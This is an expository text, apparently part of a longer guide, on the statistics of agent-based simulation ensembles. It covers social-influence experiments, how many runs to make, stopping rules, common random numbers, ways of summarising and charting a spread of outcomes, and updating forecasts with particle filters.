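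He found the same movement after the false chart. In 20 pairs of songs, the swap had favoured the song that independent listeners liked less, and that song's advantage shrank in every pair. Among later visitors, the song ranked first before the swap again had more downloads than the one ranked last, 75 to 74 in one world and 99 to 58 in the other.

These experiments ended before the process had finished, so van de Rijt ran a longer one with 5,068 people. They chose between two options on seven questions, such as which wallpaper or piece of music they preferred. He gave the less-liked option a fake lead of about 93% to 7%. The first hundred people chose it about half the time, but the better-liked option eventually won a majority on all seven questions.

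Van de Rijt accepts that market shares differed between the Music Lab worlds. His claim is about the order of the songs, so both findings can be true. Salganik and colleagues found that unpredictability (U) leveled off before the experiments ended, but U counts every download since the start, so it still includes the effect of early luck. Van de Rijt's analysis of the later halves excludes the early downloads.

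Krumme and colleagues simulated a longer version of the chart experiment, using an urn model in which popularity affects which songs people try but not whether they download a song after hearing it. The model closely reproduced the experiment over its real length of about 2,500 listens, and they then extended it to 100,000. When simulated people chose alone, the differences between worlds almost vanished. When they saw the counts, U fell only from 1.2 to 0.8 percentage points. If the model is right, a forecaster could soon become fairly confident about which songs will lead but remain unsure for much longer about how large their shares will be.

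### Which party takes which side

Macy, Deri and colleagues (2019), in *Opinion cascades and the unpredictability of partisan polarization*, applied the parallel-worlds design to politics. They recruited 4,581 Democrats and Republicans for two experiments, each with ten worlds, and asked for their views on 20 unfamiliar issues, such as robot lawyers and a ban on cryptocurrencies. In eight of the ten worlds, but not the other two, participants could see which party had been more likely to agree with a statement so far.

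One experiment was a plain survey of 2,271 people. Seeing the parties' positions more than doubled the gap between Democrats and Republicans, but on 13 of the 20 issues, Democrats were the more favourable party in some worlds and Republicans in others. Between any two influence worlds, the parties swapped sides on an issue 49% of the time, close to the 50% expected by chance. Someone who saw only one of these worlds would have found a clear partisan divide and could easily have explained it by the parties' values.

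The first ten people to answer had a large effect on later answers. Their partisan split on an issue had a correlation of 0.67 with the split among everyone who came after them. The split in the independent worlds predicted this later split less well, with a correlation that the article gives as 0.18 in one place and 0.43 in another.

The other experiment was a game in which people could win $100 by predicting which party would agree more. Before giving their own opinion, they had to choose an explanation for their party's position and then make the prediction. Macy and colleagues expected the game to strengthen social influence, but these two tasks seem to have shifted people's attention from earlier participants' views to the issues. The independent worlds then predicted the outcome better (a correlation of 0.69) than the first ten people did (0.42). People's own opinions are thus more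 useful to a forecaster when people pay less attention to each other.

Macy and colleagues also checked whether their worlds became more alike over time, as van de Rijt had reported. They compared the first, middle and last thirds of participants and found no sign of this, though they can't rule out that it would happen eventually. Their design made convergence less likely than Music Lab's did. Music Lab showed exact download counts, so each download of an unpopular song slightly improved its position. Macy and colleagues showed only which party was ahead, and a few dissenters didn't change that. In a simple version with two options, if 62% of newcomers always side with the current leader, its share settles near 62% and the other option can't gradually catch up.

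Macy and colleagues defend this choice by arguing that people usually know which party backs an issue but not how popular it is within each party. That seems right for much everyday talk, although opinion polls publish percentages. So in a model, what agents are told about one another can determine whether the spread between runs fades or persists.

### From songs to elections, wars and economies

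Salganik and colleagues expect social influence to be far stronger in real cultural markets, where advertising, critics and the media also play a part. But nobody can observe parallel versions of those markets, so Salganik and Watts leave open how much of real success is luck. Other researchers have since studied that question on Twitter.

Luck may also last longer where unpopular options are hard to find. Van de Rijt tested this by showing some participants only the options that two earlier participants had chosen, which left them no choice if both had chosen the same one. Under this restriction, the less-liked option locked in on two of the seven questions. Shops that stock only bestsellers limit choice in a similar way. He also expects lock-in where a product becomes more useful as others adopt it, as in Arthur's theory, or where people punish those who deviate.

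The political experiment is a better model of how people form opinions on a new issue than of how they vote in an election. Macy and colleagues chose topics on which people had few settled opinions, and they acknowledge that religious and ideological commitments shape views on issues such as reproductive rights. Most voters in a national election already have such commitments. Early movers in real politics are also often party leaders rather than ten random strangers. Macy and colleagues mention Richard Nixon's wage and price controls of 1971, after which ordinary Republicans reversed their position. A forecaster may know something about what a leader will do, which would make the outcome less random than in the experiment.

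Wars are even less like what these experiments tested. A few leaders may make the crucial decisions, and they hide information from each other. *Predictability of Complex Systems* (Xu, Bi and colleagues, 2025) reviews work by Thomas Chadefaux, who points out that an adversary who learns of a forecast can change plans and make it wrong. Participants in Music Lab had no reason to bluff, so its results can't be used to estimate how much the possible courses of a war might vary.

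Economic growth is more predictable in some countries than in others. Xu and colleagues describe research that places each country on a map by its income and the range and sophistication of its exports. In some regions of the map, countries have followed similar paths, so past cases are a good guide to the future. In other regions, which include many countries that depend on exporting natural resources, the paths have varied widely. Five-year forecasts based on this map had an average error about 25% lower than the International Monetary Fund's. A forecaster could therefore justify a narrower spread of predicted outcomes for a country with many advanced industries than for one that depends mainly on oil.

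## Deciding how many runs to make

Running a model more times measures the spread of its outcomes more precisely but does not reduce it. In the ten-person rumour model, the number of people who hear the news has a standard deviation of 1.74, and the rumour reaches half the group or fewer in about 9% of runs. Both would still be true if a modeller ran it a million times.

*Number of replications*, a teaching page on healthcare simulation, gives an example in which more runs made the estimated mean more precise but barely changed the spread between runs. It uses a model of patients waiting for a doctor. After 10 runs, the average wait had a standard deviation of 0.812 minutes between runs, and the margin of error around the overall mean was 12%. After 50 runs, the standard deviation was 0.811 minutes, but the margin of error had shrunk to 5%.

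A shaded band around a line on a chart can show either the confidence interval for the average or the range of likely outcomes, so the two are easy to confuse. After 10,000 runs of the rumour model, the 95% confidence interval for the average would be about 7.97 to 8.03 people. Someone who mistook that for the range of likely outcomes would not expect only five people to hear the rumour, although this happens in about 4% of runs.

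### Standard errors

An average over n independent runs has a standard error of s/√n, where s is the standard deviation between runs. For the rumour model, the standard error is 0.17 people after 100 runs and 0.017 after 10,000. Halving it takes four times as many runs. About 95% of the time, the average falls within 1.96 standard errors of the value that endless runs would give.

With few runs, the standard deviation s is itself uncertain, so the multiplier has to be larger, at 2.26 for ten runs and 4.30 for three. Language-model agents are expensive to run, and *SocioVerse2* (2026) made only three runs per language model in one set of tests, compared with ten for its rule-based control. With three runs, the margin around the average is about 2.5 standard deviations on either side.

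A probability is an average too. If each run scores 1 when the event happens and 0 when it doesn't, the average score is the estimated probability p, and its standard error is √(p(1 − p)/n). For an event with a probability of 0.1, this gives:

| Runs | Standard error | 95% margin |
|---|---|---|
| 100 | 0.030 | ±5.9 percentage points |
| 1,000 | 0.0095 | ±1.9 percentage points |
| 10,000 | 0.003 | ±0.6 percentage points |

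To find the number of runs for a chosen margin w, solve for n:

n = p(1 − p)(1.96/w)²

Byrne's *How Many Times Should a Stochastic Model Be Run?* tabulates this formula. A margin of one percentage point requires 9,604 runs when p is 0.5, the worst case. Byrne also gives the example of a model that should make errors on 3.6% of trials in one condition and 7% in another. To keep the two confidence intervals from overlapping, each margin can be at most 1.7 points, which requires 462 runs for the first condition and 866 for the second.

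The right number of runs depends on what the forecaster wants to know. In the rumour model, about 47 runs are enough to estimate the average to within half a person. It takes about 3,200 runs to estimate, to within one percentage point, the 9% chance that the rumour reaches half the group or fewer.

### Rare events

The standard error formula fails when an event never happens in the ensemble. The estimate of p and its calculated error are then both zero, which would mean that the event is certainly impossible.

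If the hospitals never overflow in 300 runs, the model may still give overflow a probability of about 1%. An event with probability p fails to happen in n independent runs with probability (1 − p)ⁿ. For a 1% event and 300 runs, this is 0.99³⁰⁰, or about 5%. Setting (1 − p)ⁿ to 0.05 and solving for p gives an approximate 95% upper limit of 3/n, which statisticians call the rule of three. After 3,000 runs without the event, the upper limit is about 0.1%.

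On average, the rumour reaches only two people in one run out of 81. A set of 100 runs has a 29% chance of containing no such run, and a modeller who saw none might report that at least three people always hear the rumour.

Even when a rare event occurs in some runs, the estimate of its probability can be imprecise. The standard error, as a fraction of the estimate, is about 1/√k, where k is the number of runs in which the event occurred. In 10,000 runs, a one-in-a-thousand event occurs about ten times, so the standard error is nearly a third of the estimate. Reducing it to a tenth takes about 100 occurrences, or 100,000 runs.

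### Is a run a piece of data?

Psychologists who simulate human thinking often run the model once for each person in the experiment they want to explain. *Determining the Number of Simulation Runs* (Ritter, Schoelles and colleagues, 2011) argues that a simulation is a theory, so modellers should find out what it predicts instead of taking such a small sample of its behaviour. An experimenter may test only 22 people because testing is expensive, but that is no reason to accept the same sampling error in the theory's predictions.

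Their own example is a model of people doing mental subtraction under stress. The model completed 61 subtractions in four minutes on its first run, but averaged about 54 over 100 runs. They calculate that it would take 199 runs to estimate the average to within half a subtraction.

Byrne describes the runs as a sample from the infinite population of all possible runs. In practice, this leads to the same formulas as Ritter and colleagues' view, though it sounds like the opposite. Byrne also rejects one run per participant, except where each run represents a particular person. But Ritter and colleagues' view makes the kind of error clearer. The rules and inputs already determine the exact distribution, as in the rumour table, and running the model approximates it. A modeller can make the approximation error as small as computing time allows without learning anything more about whether the rules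 are right.

### Stopping rules

Many modellers pick a round number. Ritter and colleagues found that more than a third of 33 papers from a 2004 conference on cognitive modelling didn't report the number of runs. None of the 33 gave a reason for their number beyond matching the number of participants or getting "stable performance".

A slightly better method is to keep adding runs until the running average stops moving. *A Hybrid ABM-PDE Framework for Real-World Infectious Disease Simulations* (2025) applies this rule to the average error of an epidemic model. In one test of 100 runs, each further run changed the average by less than 2% after 77 runs and by less than 1% after 92.

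Stopping when the running average looks flat is an easy rule to use, but it tends to stop too early. Each new run changes the average by the difference between its result and the old average, divided by the new number of runs. If s is the standard deviation across runs, a typical change after 100 runs is about s/100, while the standard error is s/10. The line on the chart therefore looks flat even though the average may still be off by ten times the size of the last change, so it helps to check the margin of error as well. In *A Hybrid Discrete-Event and Agent-Based Simulation Approach to Model Circular Supply Chains* (2026), the running average of surgical scissors used in nine hospitals looked steady after about 20 runs, when its 99% margin was below 1% of the mean. The modellers made 30 runs to be safe.

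Other modellers track the coefficient of variation, which is the standard deviation divided by the mean (0.22 for the rumour model). They might calculate it after 100, 500 and 1,000 runs and stop once it changes by less than 0.01. Because it has no units, they can use the same threshold for deaths and for house prices. They can also use it to check whether the estimate of the spread has settled, which matters more to a forecaster than the average alone. But it becomes erratic when the mean is close to zero, as it might be for the change in a party's share of the vote.

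A third rule is to choose the width of the confidence interval in advance and run the model until the interval is that narrow. If there are several outcomes, the runs continue until every outcome's interval is narrow enough. In the waiting-room model, the doctor's workload needed 3 runs to reach a 10% margin, but the waiting time needed 18.

This rule is the best default for most forecasts, because the modeller chooses the margin in the units of the forecast and can apply it to a probability as well as an average. But it isn't perfectly reliable. In *Review on Monte Carlo Simulation Stopping Rules*, Bicher, Wastian and colleagues (2022) tested it on an epidemic spreading over a grid of 400 cells, where about one run in twelve died out immediately. They made a million runs to find the true average peak, which was 17.7 infected cells, then drew from those results to imitate 10,000 separate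 studies. Each study stopped when the usual formula gave 95% confidence that its average was within two cells of the true one.

The studies stopped after 178 runs on average, and 548 of them missed the target, slightly more than the 500 that 95% confidence allows. A stricter rule based on Chebyshev's inequality, which holds for any distribution with a finite variance, missed only once but needed 932 runs. For most purposes, the extra accuracy isn't worth five times the computing. Bicher and colleagues recommend setting a minimum number of runs before the rule can stop the simulation, because the first few results can be close together by chance and make s look far too small.

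### Letting software decide

A model can need more runs at some time steps than at others to reach the same precision. Statistical model checking, a family of methods from computer science, handles this automatically. Pangallo, Giachini and Vandin (2025), in *Statistical Model Checking of NetLogo Models*, connected the tool MultiVeStA to NetLogo, a popular platform for agent-based models. The user specifies an outcome, a confidence level and an interval width. The tool makes a batch of runs and calculates an interval for each time step. It then makes more runs, collecting results only for the steps that are not yet precise enough, until every interval is narrow enough.

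They tried the tool on the Artificial Anasazi model, which simulates households farming a valley in Arizona between the years 800 and 1350. Earlier studies had used 15 runs to judge how well the model fitted the archaeological record. An interval ten households wide at 99% confidence required fewer than 20 runs in the quiet early years, but between 100 and 600 in the volatile period from 1050 to 1150. The narrower intervals from these extra runs showed that the model's average did not match the actual number of households in that period. With only 15 runs, the intervals were so wide that they included the actual number, and a modeller might have concluded that the average matched it.

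In a second model, of territorial birds, ten runs were often enough when the birds' chance of survival was very high or very low. Near the point where the population switched between survival and extinction, some settings needed 100 runs or more, and one needed 350. A fixed number of runs is therefore most likely to be too small in the cases forecasters care about most, where the outcome could go either way.

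The tool estimates averages, and Pangallo and colleagues leave quantiles to future work. An average can be estimated very precisely and still not describe any likely outcome, as in Arthur's majority-rule urn. The tool's long-run analysis also doesn't yet cover path-dependent models that settle into different outcomes from run to run.

### Statistical power and the Ω test

Modellers comparing the results of two policies can choose the number of runs by statistical power, the probability that a test detects a real difference of a given size. Secchi and Seri (2016), in *Controlling for false negatives in agent-based models*, examined 75 simulation experiments from 69 articles on management and social simulation published between 2010 and 2013. They classed 42 as underpowered, 10 as overpowered and 4 as fine, and couldn't calculate the power of the other 19. Only one article had used a power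 analysis to choose its number of runs.

Secchi and Seri didn't know the real effect sizes, so these figures depend on assumed ones. On average, the experiments had a 42% chance of detecting small effects at the 1% significance level and a 78% chance of detecting medium-sized ones.

Secchi and Seri recommend a power of 95% at the 1% level, which is stricter than usual in experiments on people, because runs are cheaper than people. They give an approximate formula for the number of runs per setting:

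n ≈ 14.091 × J^(−0.640) × ES^(−1.986)

J is the number of settings and ES is the effect size. With two policies, an ES of 0.1 means that their averages differ by a fifth of a standard deviation, and the formula gives 875 runs for each policy. With an ES of 0.3, it gives about 99. To use the formula, the modeller has to decide beforehand how large a difference would matter. *Surrogate Modeling and Explainable Artificial Intelligence for Complex Systems* (2025) still cites the same thresholds as a rigorous way to choose the number of runs.

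With enough runs, almost any difference becomes statistically significant. Hofmann, Meyer-Nieberg and Uhlig (2018) fitted two models to samples from the same distribution, so the models differed only slightly. A test on 50 results from each model found no significant difference, but a test on 500 found one. A tiny p-value may therefore reflect only the large number of runs.

Lofgren, Myers and Fefferman (2026), in *When is Enough Enough?*, want to replace significance testing with the Ω (omega) test. The modeller makes at least 30 runs and calculates Z for each outcome by dividing the variance by the mean and multiplying by 100. After each further run, the modeller calculates how much Z has changed. The modeller stops when the change for every outcome has stayed below a threshold, Ω, for a fixed number of consecutive runs.

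The test is simple and gives reviewers a stated reason for the number of runs, but its ratio, Z, depends on the units. If a modeller counts deaths in thousands instead of individually, Z becomes a thousand times smaller and reaches the same threshold after fewer runs. The test also shares a weakness with the running average, because each new run changes Z less and less even while the estimate is still uncertain. Runs beyond the threshold can still reveal rare events, contrary to Lofgren and colleagues' claim that they give no new insight. A disaster with a 1% probability has a 37% chance of not appearing in the first 100 runs, and the variance may look stable without it.

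The objection to p-values is still sound. A forecaster comparing policies should report how much their outcomes differ, with a margin of error, and let the reader judge whether the difference matters.

### Common random numbers

A comparison between policies takes far fewer runs if both policies face the same luck. The variance of the difference between outcomes X and Y is:

Var(X − Y) = Var(X) + Var(Y) − 2Cov(X, Y)

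Suppose the number of deaths has a standard deviation of 100 across runs under each of two vaccination policies. If the runs are independent, the difference in deaths between the policies has a standard deviation of 141. If the modeller can pair the runs so that their outcomes have a correlation of 0.9, that standard deviation falls to 45, and a tenth as many runs give the same precision.

The simplest way to pair runs is to give them the same seed. *CAPIRE Intervention Lab* (2025), a model of engineering students dropping out, uses the same seeds for eight policies, with 100 runs of each. But *Noise-free comparison of stochastic agent-based simulations using common random numbers* (Klein, Abeysuriya and colleagues, 2024) explains why a shared seed often isn't enough. Most epidemic models take all their random numbers from one generator. Once one run uses a number that the other doesn't,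 every later number may go to a different decision. In the rumour model, a caller who draws their own number has to draw again, and the extra draw shifts the draws for all later calls.

Klein and colleagues solve this by giving each type of decision its own stream of random numbers and each agent a fixed position in every stream. Whether a person recovers on day 40 then depends on the same draw under both policies, whatever happened to everyone else. For infections, the method combines the draws of the two people who meet.

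They tested the method on a programme to prevent fatal bleeding after childbirth. When the programme reached 10% of mothers, they needed 38 times fewer runs to estimate the deaths prevented than with a shared seed alone. At 90% coverage, the reduction was only threefold, because the programme changed so many lives that the paired runs had less in common. The reduction also shrinks over time. In a model of male circumcision to prevent HIV, the number of runs needed to estimate infections averted fell 24-fold after five years but only 1.4-fold after fifty.

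With ordinary shared seeds, continuing the programme appeared to cause extra infections in many pairs of runs of the HIV model. Once the draws matched, this happened in very few pairs, and in those the extra infections came from real chains of events in the model. Matching the draws doesn't narrow the distribution for either policy, so a health minister who wants to know how many people may die still needs the full spread of outcomes.

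### What counts as an independent run

All these formulas assume independent runs, so each run needs its own seed. *Enhancing Computational Efficiency in NetLogo* (2026) recommends using the run number as the seed, which makes every run different but still reproducible.

Agents within a run are usually not independent. In a Pólya urn, any two draws have a correlation of 1/3, because both depend on the early draws. A run with 1,000 customers therefore estimates the average red share about as precisely as three independent customers would. (The effective number is n/(1 + (n − 1)/3), which never exceeds three.) A modeller who treated the 1,000 customers as independent would calculate a standard error of at most 0.016, but the true figure is 0.289.

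*An Agent-Based Simulation of Regularity-Driven Student Attrition* (2025) reports 100 runs of 1,343 students each as 134,300 observations. That count is reasonable if no student's result affects another's. If students influence one another, the sample size for the overall dropout rate may be much closer to 100.

A year of daily figures from one run does not give 365 independent results, because if 300 people are ill on Monday, about as many will be ill on Tuesday. In an ergodic model, a modeller can divide one very long run into blocks and, if the blocks are long enough, treat their averages as nearly independent. This doesn't work in a path-dependent model, however long the blocks are, because the same early chance events affect every block.

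Modellers who want a long-run average also discard the initial transient, or warm-up. Earlier work on the bird model discarded the first two years, but Pangallo and colleagues found that this was too short because some populations took longer to die out. With the two-year warm-up, bird numbers seemed to rise gradually as the survival probability increased, but with a longer one, the birds died out below a probability of about 0.97 and persisted above it.

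A forecast that starts from today's conditions usually needs no warm-up of this kind. If an epidemic model begins with the people who are infected now, discarding its first few weeks would remove the part of the forecast that hospitals need. When the current infections are uncertain, the modeller also has to divide the available runs between trying more starting values and repeating each one.

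## Reading the spread of outcomes

Suppose a company is about to launch a payment app in a town where people tend to copy their neighbours. Its modellers simulate the first two years 1,000 times, with the same inputs and a fresh seed each time. At the end of each run they record the share of residents who use the app, to the nearest 5%. Early luck decides whether the copying takes hold, so the results of this invented example fall into two groups, with 620 runs near 10% and 380 near 80%:

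| Final adoption | 5% | 10% | 15% | 75% | 80% | 85% |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Number of runs | 150 | 320 | 150 | 90 | 200 | 90 |

The mean is 36.6%, but no run ended between 15% and 75%. If the company bought equipment for 37% of residents, it would have either more than twice what it needed or less than half.

### What each summary hides

A histogram, which draws these counts as bars, is the best place to start because it shows the gap. Its shape depends on the width of the bars, however, and a smooth curve drawn over them may put some probability in the gap, where no run ended. The histogram also leaves out time, so two ensembles could have the same histogram even if adoption took off in the first month in one and the last month in the other.

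Quantiles come from sorting the runs from lowest to highest. Here the 250th run ended at 10%, the 500th at 15% (the median) and the 750th at 80%. The middle half of the runs spans 10% to 80%, and someone who saw only that range might wrongly think 40% was a likely result. The median is also unstable when the two groups are close in size. If 130 of the low runs had ended high instead, the mean would have risen by 9 points, but the median would have jumped from 15% to 75%.

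If local shops will accept the app once half the residents use it, the company mainly needs the probability that adoption crosses 50%. With 1,000 runs, the estimate is 38%, give or take 3 points. This doesn't show how far past 50% adoption goes, so it helps to report several thresholds. The probability of reaching 80% is 29%, and the probability of reaching 85% is only 9%.

The tails, meaning the rare results at either end, matter most for capacity but contain the fewest runs. More runs may exceed the highest result in an ensemble. Tails can also vanish when forecasters combine models. *Characterising information gains and losses when collecting multiple epidemic model outputs* (Sherratt, Srivastava and colleagues, 2024) compared two ways of combining three models' projections of COVID-19 cases in Spain. The two methods gave similar central estimates, but the upper 98% limit averaged 1,016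 weekly cases per 100,000 people when pooling all the individual runs and 173 when taking the median of the three models' quantiles.

When outcomes fall into two separate groups, it is clearer to describe each one. Epidemic sizes, for example, often have one peak for outbreaks that die out early and another for those that become epidemics. *EpiFire*, a program that simulates epidemics on contact networks, searches the results for a single large gap and calculates separate statistics for each side. For the app, the forecast would be a 62% chance of ending between 5% and 15% and a 38% chance of ending between 75% and 85%.

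### If somebody wants one number

The best single-number forecast depends on how bad each possible error is, which statisticians express as a loss function. Under squared error, a miss of 20 points counts four times as much as a miss of 10. The average squared error of a forecast x equals the variance of the outcomes plus (mean − x)², so it is lowest when x is the mean.

Under absolute error, a miss of 20 points costs only twice as much as a miss of 10. Raising the forecast by a point brings it a point closer to every run above it and takes it a point further from every run below. It pays to keep raising it until half the runs lie below, which gives the median. If a near miss is worth no more than a wild one, the best choice is the most common outcome, the mode. Here is how the three would do in the example:

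| Forecast | Root of average squared error | Average absolute error | Exactly right |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mean, 36.6% | 34.2 points | 33.0 points | 0% of runs |
| Median, 15% | 40.4 points | 27.8 points | 15% of runs |
| Mode, 10% | 43.3 points | 28.1 points | 32% of runs |

The 32% figure for the mode is partly a result of rounding. If the modellers recorded adoption to the nearest tenth of a percentage point, far fewer runs would share the same value, and the mode might change.

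Perhaps none of these suits the company. Suppose each percentage point of unmet demand costs it twice as much as each point of idle capacity. Raising the forecast by one point from 15% wastes one unit of money in each of 620 runs but saves two units in each of 380, a total saving of 760. Further increases are worthwhile up to 75%, the two-thirds quantile. The company could therefore use the same ensemble to justify planning for 15% or for 75%, depending on its costs.

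In *Making and Evaluating Point Forecasts*, Gneiting (2009) shows that the best point forecast can depend on how errors are scored. He simulated a volatile asset price for 100,000 days with three forecasters. A statistician knew the true process and forecast its mean each day, an optimist always forecast 5, and a pessimist always forecast 0.05. The statistician did best on squared error, the pessimist (narrowly) on absolute error, and the optimist on error as a fraction of the forecast. Gneiting argues that anyone who requests a point forecast should either announce the scoring rule in advance or ask for a particular summary, such as the mean or a quantile. Forecasters can also publish several summaries. The Bank of England's Inflation Report gave the mean, the median and the mode, according to *Is the mode elicitable relative to unimodal distributions?* (2021).

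### Bands that no run follows

Forecast charts often show a shaded band over time. To draw a 90% band, a modeller usually marks the 5th and 95th percentiles of all the runs' values for each month, then joins the marks across months. Each edge of the band therefore combines values from different runs.

This can mislead the company about new sign-ups, which it needs staff to process. Suppose each of the 380 successful runs has a five-month rush, in which 5%, 15%, 25%, 15% and 5% of the town sign up, with few sign-ups at other times. The busiest month is equally likely to be any of eight months. In any given month, fewer than 5% of the 1,000 runs (at most 48) have 25% of the town signing up, so the top of the band never rises above 15%. If the company hired only enough staff for the top of the band, it would be short-staffed in the busiest month of every successful run. Although the band is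 labelled 90%, at most 62% of the runs stay inside it throughout.

Juul, Græsbøll and colleagues (2020) argue in *Fixed-time descriptive statistics underestimate extremes of epidemic curve ensembles* that standard epidemic charts underestimate the extremes of the curves because they summarize each date separately, and so hide critical information about the epidemic.

Their alternative, the curve box plot, ranks whole curves. The modeller picks a few curves at random, finds the highest and lowest of them at each date, and checks which curves in the ensemble stay between those limits. After many repeats, the modeller ranks the curves that stayed inside most often as the most central, and shades the area covered by the most central half of the ensemble. A central curve's peak then appears at its full height. The shading can still cover an empty gap between two groups of runs, though, so it won't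 fix the app forecast on its own. Juul and colleagues also suggest counting how many curves meet a condition that matters. For the app, 38% of runs include a month in which more than 20% of the town signs up.

McCabe, Kont and colleagues (2021), in *Communicating uncertainty in epidemic models*, prefer to plot individual runs next to the numbers a decision depends on, because they think methods like the curve box plot can be hard for non-specialists to read. They compared two ways of suppressing COVID-19, with 100 runs of each. One introduced restrictions on fixed dates, and the other did so whenever intensive-care occupancy reached a set level. The median curves looked very similar and did not show how the policies differed in their intensive-care shortages. With 1,500 intensive-care beds, demand exceeded capacity in 50% of runs with fixed dates and in 70% of runs with the reactive policy.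 The reactive policy's shortages were shorter, and their starting dates varied more.

Some users still want one typical curve. Averaging the curves at each date flattens the peaks or produces several small ones. In *Estimating Consensus Epidemic Trajectories via a Constrained Power Fréchet Mean*, Tomo, Tamano and Yoneoka (2026) therefore align the curves in time before combining them, and require the result to obey part of the equations behind the epidemic models. The resulting curve has a single, realistic peak and is useful for showing what an epidemic looks like, but a hospital also needs to know how much the date and height of the peak could vary.

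Whichever chart they choose, modellers should keep the complete runs. In 2022 the European COVID-19 Scenario Hub, which collects projections from several teams, switched from weekly quantiles to individual runs. Sherratt and colleagues could then calculate that cumulative totals exceeded the previous year's in 10% of the 5,920 runs. Weekly quantiles aren't enough for this calculation because they don't show which weekly values came from the same run.

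### Grouping similar runs

The two groups are obvious in the app example, but many ensembles need a systematic method for finding groups. In *Behavior-based scenario discovery using time series clustering*, Steinmann, Auping and Kwakkel (2020) group runs by their whole course over time, because reducing each run to one value can hide changes that matter to a decision. The modeller first has to choose a measure of how different two runs are. The simplest is to compare their values month by month, but then two runs with identical rushes three months apart count as very different. That is appropriate if the company needs to know when to hire, but not if it only wants to know whether a rush will come.

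A clustering algorithm then forms a chosen number of groups, K, so that runs within each group are as close as possible. Sher (2024), in *Reading Between the Boxes*, a master's thesis on a model of a coastal economy, chooses K by explained variance:

EV = 1 − (squared differences within the groups) / (squared differences in the whole ensemble)

The modeller adds groups until another one barely improves EV. For final adoption in the app example, one group explains nothing and two explain 99%, so the modeller stops at two. The algorithm will divide any ensemble into as many groups as the modeller requests, even if no real groups exist. With evenly spread outcomes, like those of a Pólya urn, two groups explain 75%, three explain 89% and four explain 94%. This slow improvement suggests that the boundaries may be arbitrary.

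Sher ran the model 40 times at each of 2,000 input settings and averaged each set of 40 runs before grouping the results. He concluded that this common shortcut isn't suitable for complex agent-based models, because averaging can erase distinct kinds of behaviour. In the app example, it would merge the failures and successes into one steady climb to 37%. It is safer to group the runs first, then show a typical run from each group along with the group's share of the ensemble. Later work, *Simulation-Based Generation and Analysis of Multidimensional Future Scenarios with Time Series Clustering*, extends the grouping to several outcomes at once.

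### Early signs of how a run will end

Once the runs are in groups, the modellers can look back for early events that separate them. In the app example, they check whether at least 3% of residents had joined by month three:

| Adoption at month three | Ended high | Ended low | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| At least 3% | 340 | 60 | 400 |
| Less than 3% | 40 | 560 | 600 |

Sher judges rules of this kind by two measures, though his rules concern a model's inputs rather than early events. Coverage is the share of interesting runs that the rule selects, here 340 of 380, or 89%. Density is the share of selected runs that are interesting, here 340 of 400, or 85%. A stricter rule, such as 5% by month three, would probably raise density and lower coverage.

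If the modellers test dozens of possible signs, some will separate the runs well by luck, so they should confirm the best one on fresh runs. A sign that predicts high adoption doesn't necessarily cause it. Perhaps a few well-connected shopkeepers joined early and brought in both the first 3% and the later crowd. Giving the app to random residents might then do little to raise adoption. The modellers can test this by adding early users at random in new runs and seeing how many end with high adoption.

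Sometimes an early sign of how a run will end also explains why it ends that way. Oswald, Suchak and Malleson (2023), in *An agent-based model of the 2020 international policy diffusion*, simulated how 164 countries adopted lockdowns in March 2020. In their model, a country either locks down on its own initiative, with around a 1% chance per day in most cases, or copies countries that resemble it. Some runs had far fewer lockdowns around 20 March than there were in reality because too few countries had acted on their own, which left the others without a similar country to copy.

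A more precise approach is to restart the model many times from one particular state and count how often it reaches one ending before the other. This frequency estimates a probability called the committor. In *Statistical Analysis of Tipping Pathways in Agent-Based Models*, Helfmann, Heitzig and colleagues (2021) define a tipping point as a state where the committor is close to one half, so the system is about as likely to reach one ending as the other. One example is a version of Granovetter's riot model with ten people in two close-knit groups. When most people in one group became active, the other group tended to follow. Someone forecasting that population's behavior should therefore watch for the first group to switch, as well as the total number of active people.

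### Updating the forecast as news arrives

At launch, the probability of high adoption is 38%. If the company counts its real users after three months and finds that they make up at least 3% of residents, it can rule out the 600 runs that had fewer at that point. Of the 400 that remain, 340 end high, so the probability rises to 85%. If the count is below 3%, the probability falls to 40/600, or about 7%. The model and its runs haven't changed, so the probability moves only because the company now knows which runs match its count.

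Real observations are often unreliable, and then it is better to give runs different weights than to discard them. Suppose the company relies on a survey that correctly classifies adoption as above or below 3% nine times out of ten. If the survey finds high adoption, each of the 400 matching runs gets a weight of 0.9 and each of the other 600 a weight of 0.1. The probability of a high ending is then:

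(0.9 × 340 + 0.1 × 40) / (0.9 × 400 + 0.1 × 600) = 310/420 = 74%

This works less well when new data arrive every month. If 40% of the remaining runs matched each observation, only about four of the original 1,000 would be left after six months. A particle filter avoids running out. It treats each run as a "particle" and repeats four steps:

1. Advance every run to the date of the next observation.
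2. Weight each run by how well it matches the observation.
3. Draw a new set of 1,000 from the old one, with probabilities proportional to the weights, so that good matches appear several times and poor ones mostly disappear.
4. Continue all the runs with fresh random numbers, so that the copies develop differently.

The surviving runs also fill in details nobody has observed. The company may know how many people use its app but not which of them are friends, and each surviving run contains one possible set of friendships.

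Oswald and colleagues tried a filter with 1,000 particles on their lockdown model, giving it the real data every five days. Compared with 1,000 ordinary runs, it cut the squared error of the average forecast by 10% to 40% during the steepest rise in lockdowns, and by nearly 75% at best. The improvement became reliable at around 500 particles. But the filter hardly helped predict which countries would lock down when. During the steepest rise, no run got much more than 60% of countries right, and a filter can only choose among the runs the model produces. They had also fitted the model to the same month's data, so the test shows that the filter can track a known event, which is easier than forecasting a new one.

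After several rounds of copying, most particles may descend from a few ancestors, which makes the ensemble look more certain than it should. If events change suddenly, there may be no run left that is close to them. Ul Haq and Richard (2026), in *Stochastic network epidemic model and particle filter*, address this in a model they apply to influenza in Japan. At each observation, they keep the half of the particles closest to the reported number of infections. They duplicate the closer half of these unchanged and replace each of the others with two copies, one with a slightly higher transmission rate and one with a slightly lower rate.

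A close match to past data doesn't guarantee a better forecast. Sherratt and colleagues weighted the Scenario Hub's runs by how closely each had matched the data so far, without resampling them. The weighted forecasts typically scored about the same as the unweighted ones. For deaths in Belgium, weighting on 14 to 26 weeks of data made the forecasts worse.

### Reporting an ensemble

To judge the app forecast, a reader needs to know how many runs the modellers made, whether they left any out, and exactly what they recorded and when. The modellers should show the full histogram, explain how they grouped the runs, and give each group's share with its margin of error. If they draw a band, they should state whether it covers 90% of the values at each date or 90% of whole runs. Drawing a few complete runs over it will show what a typical history looks like. If they give a point forecast, they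 should state which summary they used, such as the mean or median, and which loss function it suits. If they have updated the forecast with real data, they should also show the original version and give the date of the latest observation.

Most importantly, the modellers should state which inputs they varied. Every run of the app model used the same input values, so its 38% probability reflects only chance variation. If real residents copy their neighbours a little less than the model assumes, the true probability could be much lower.

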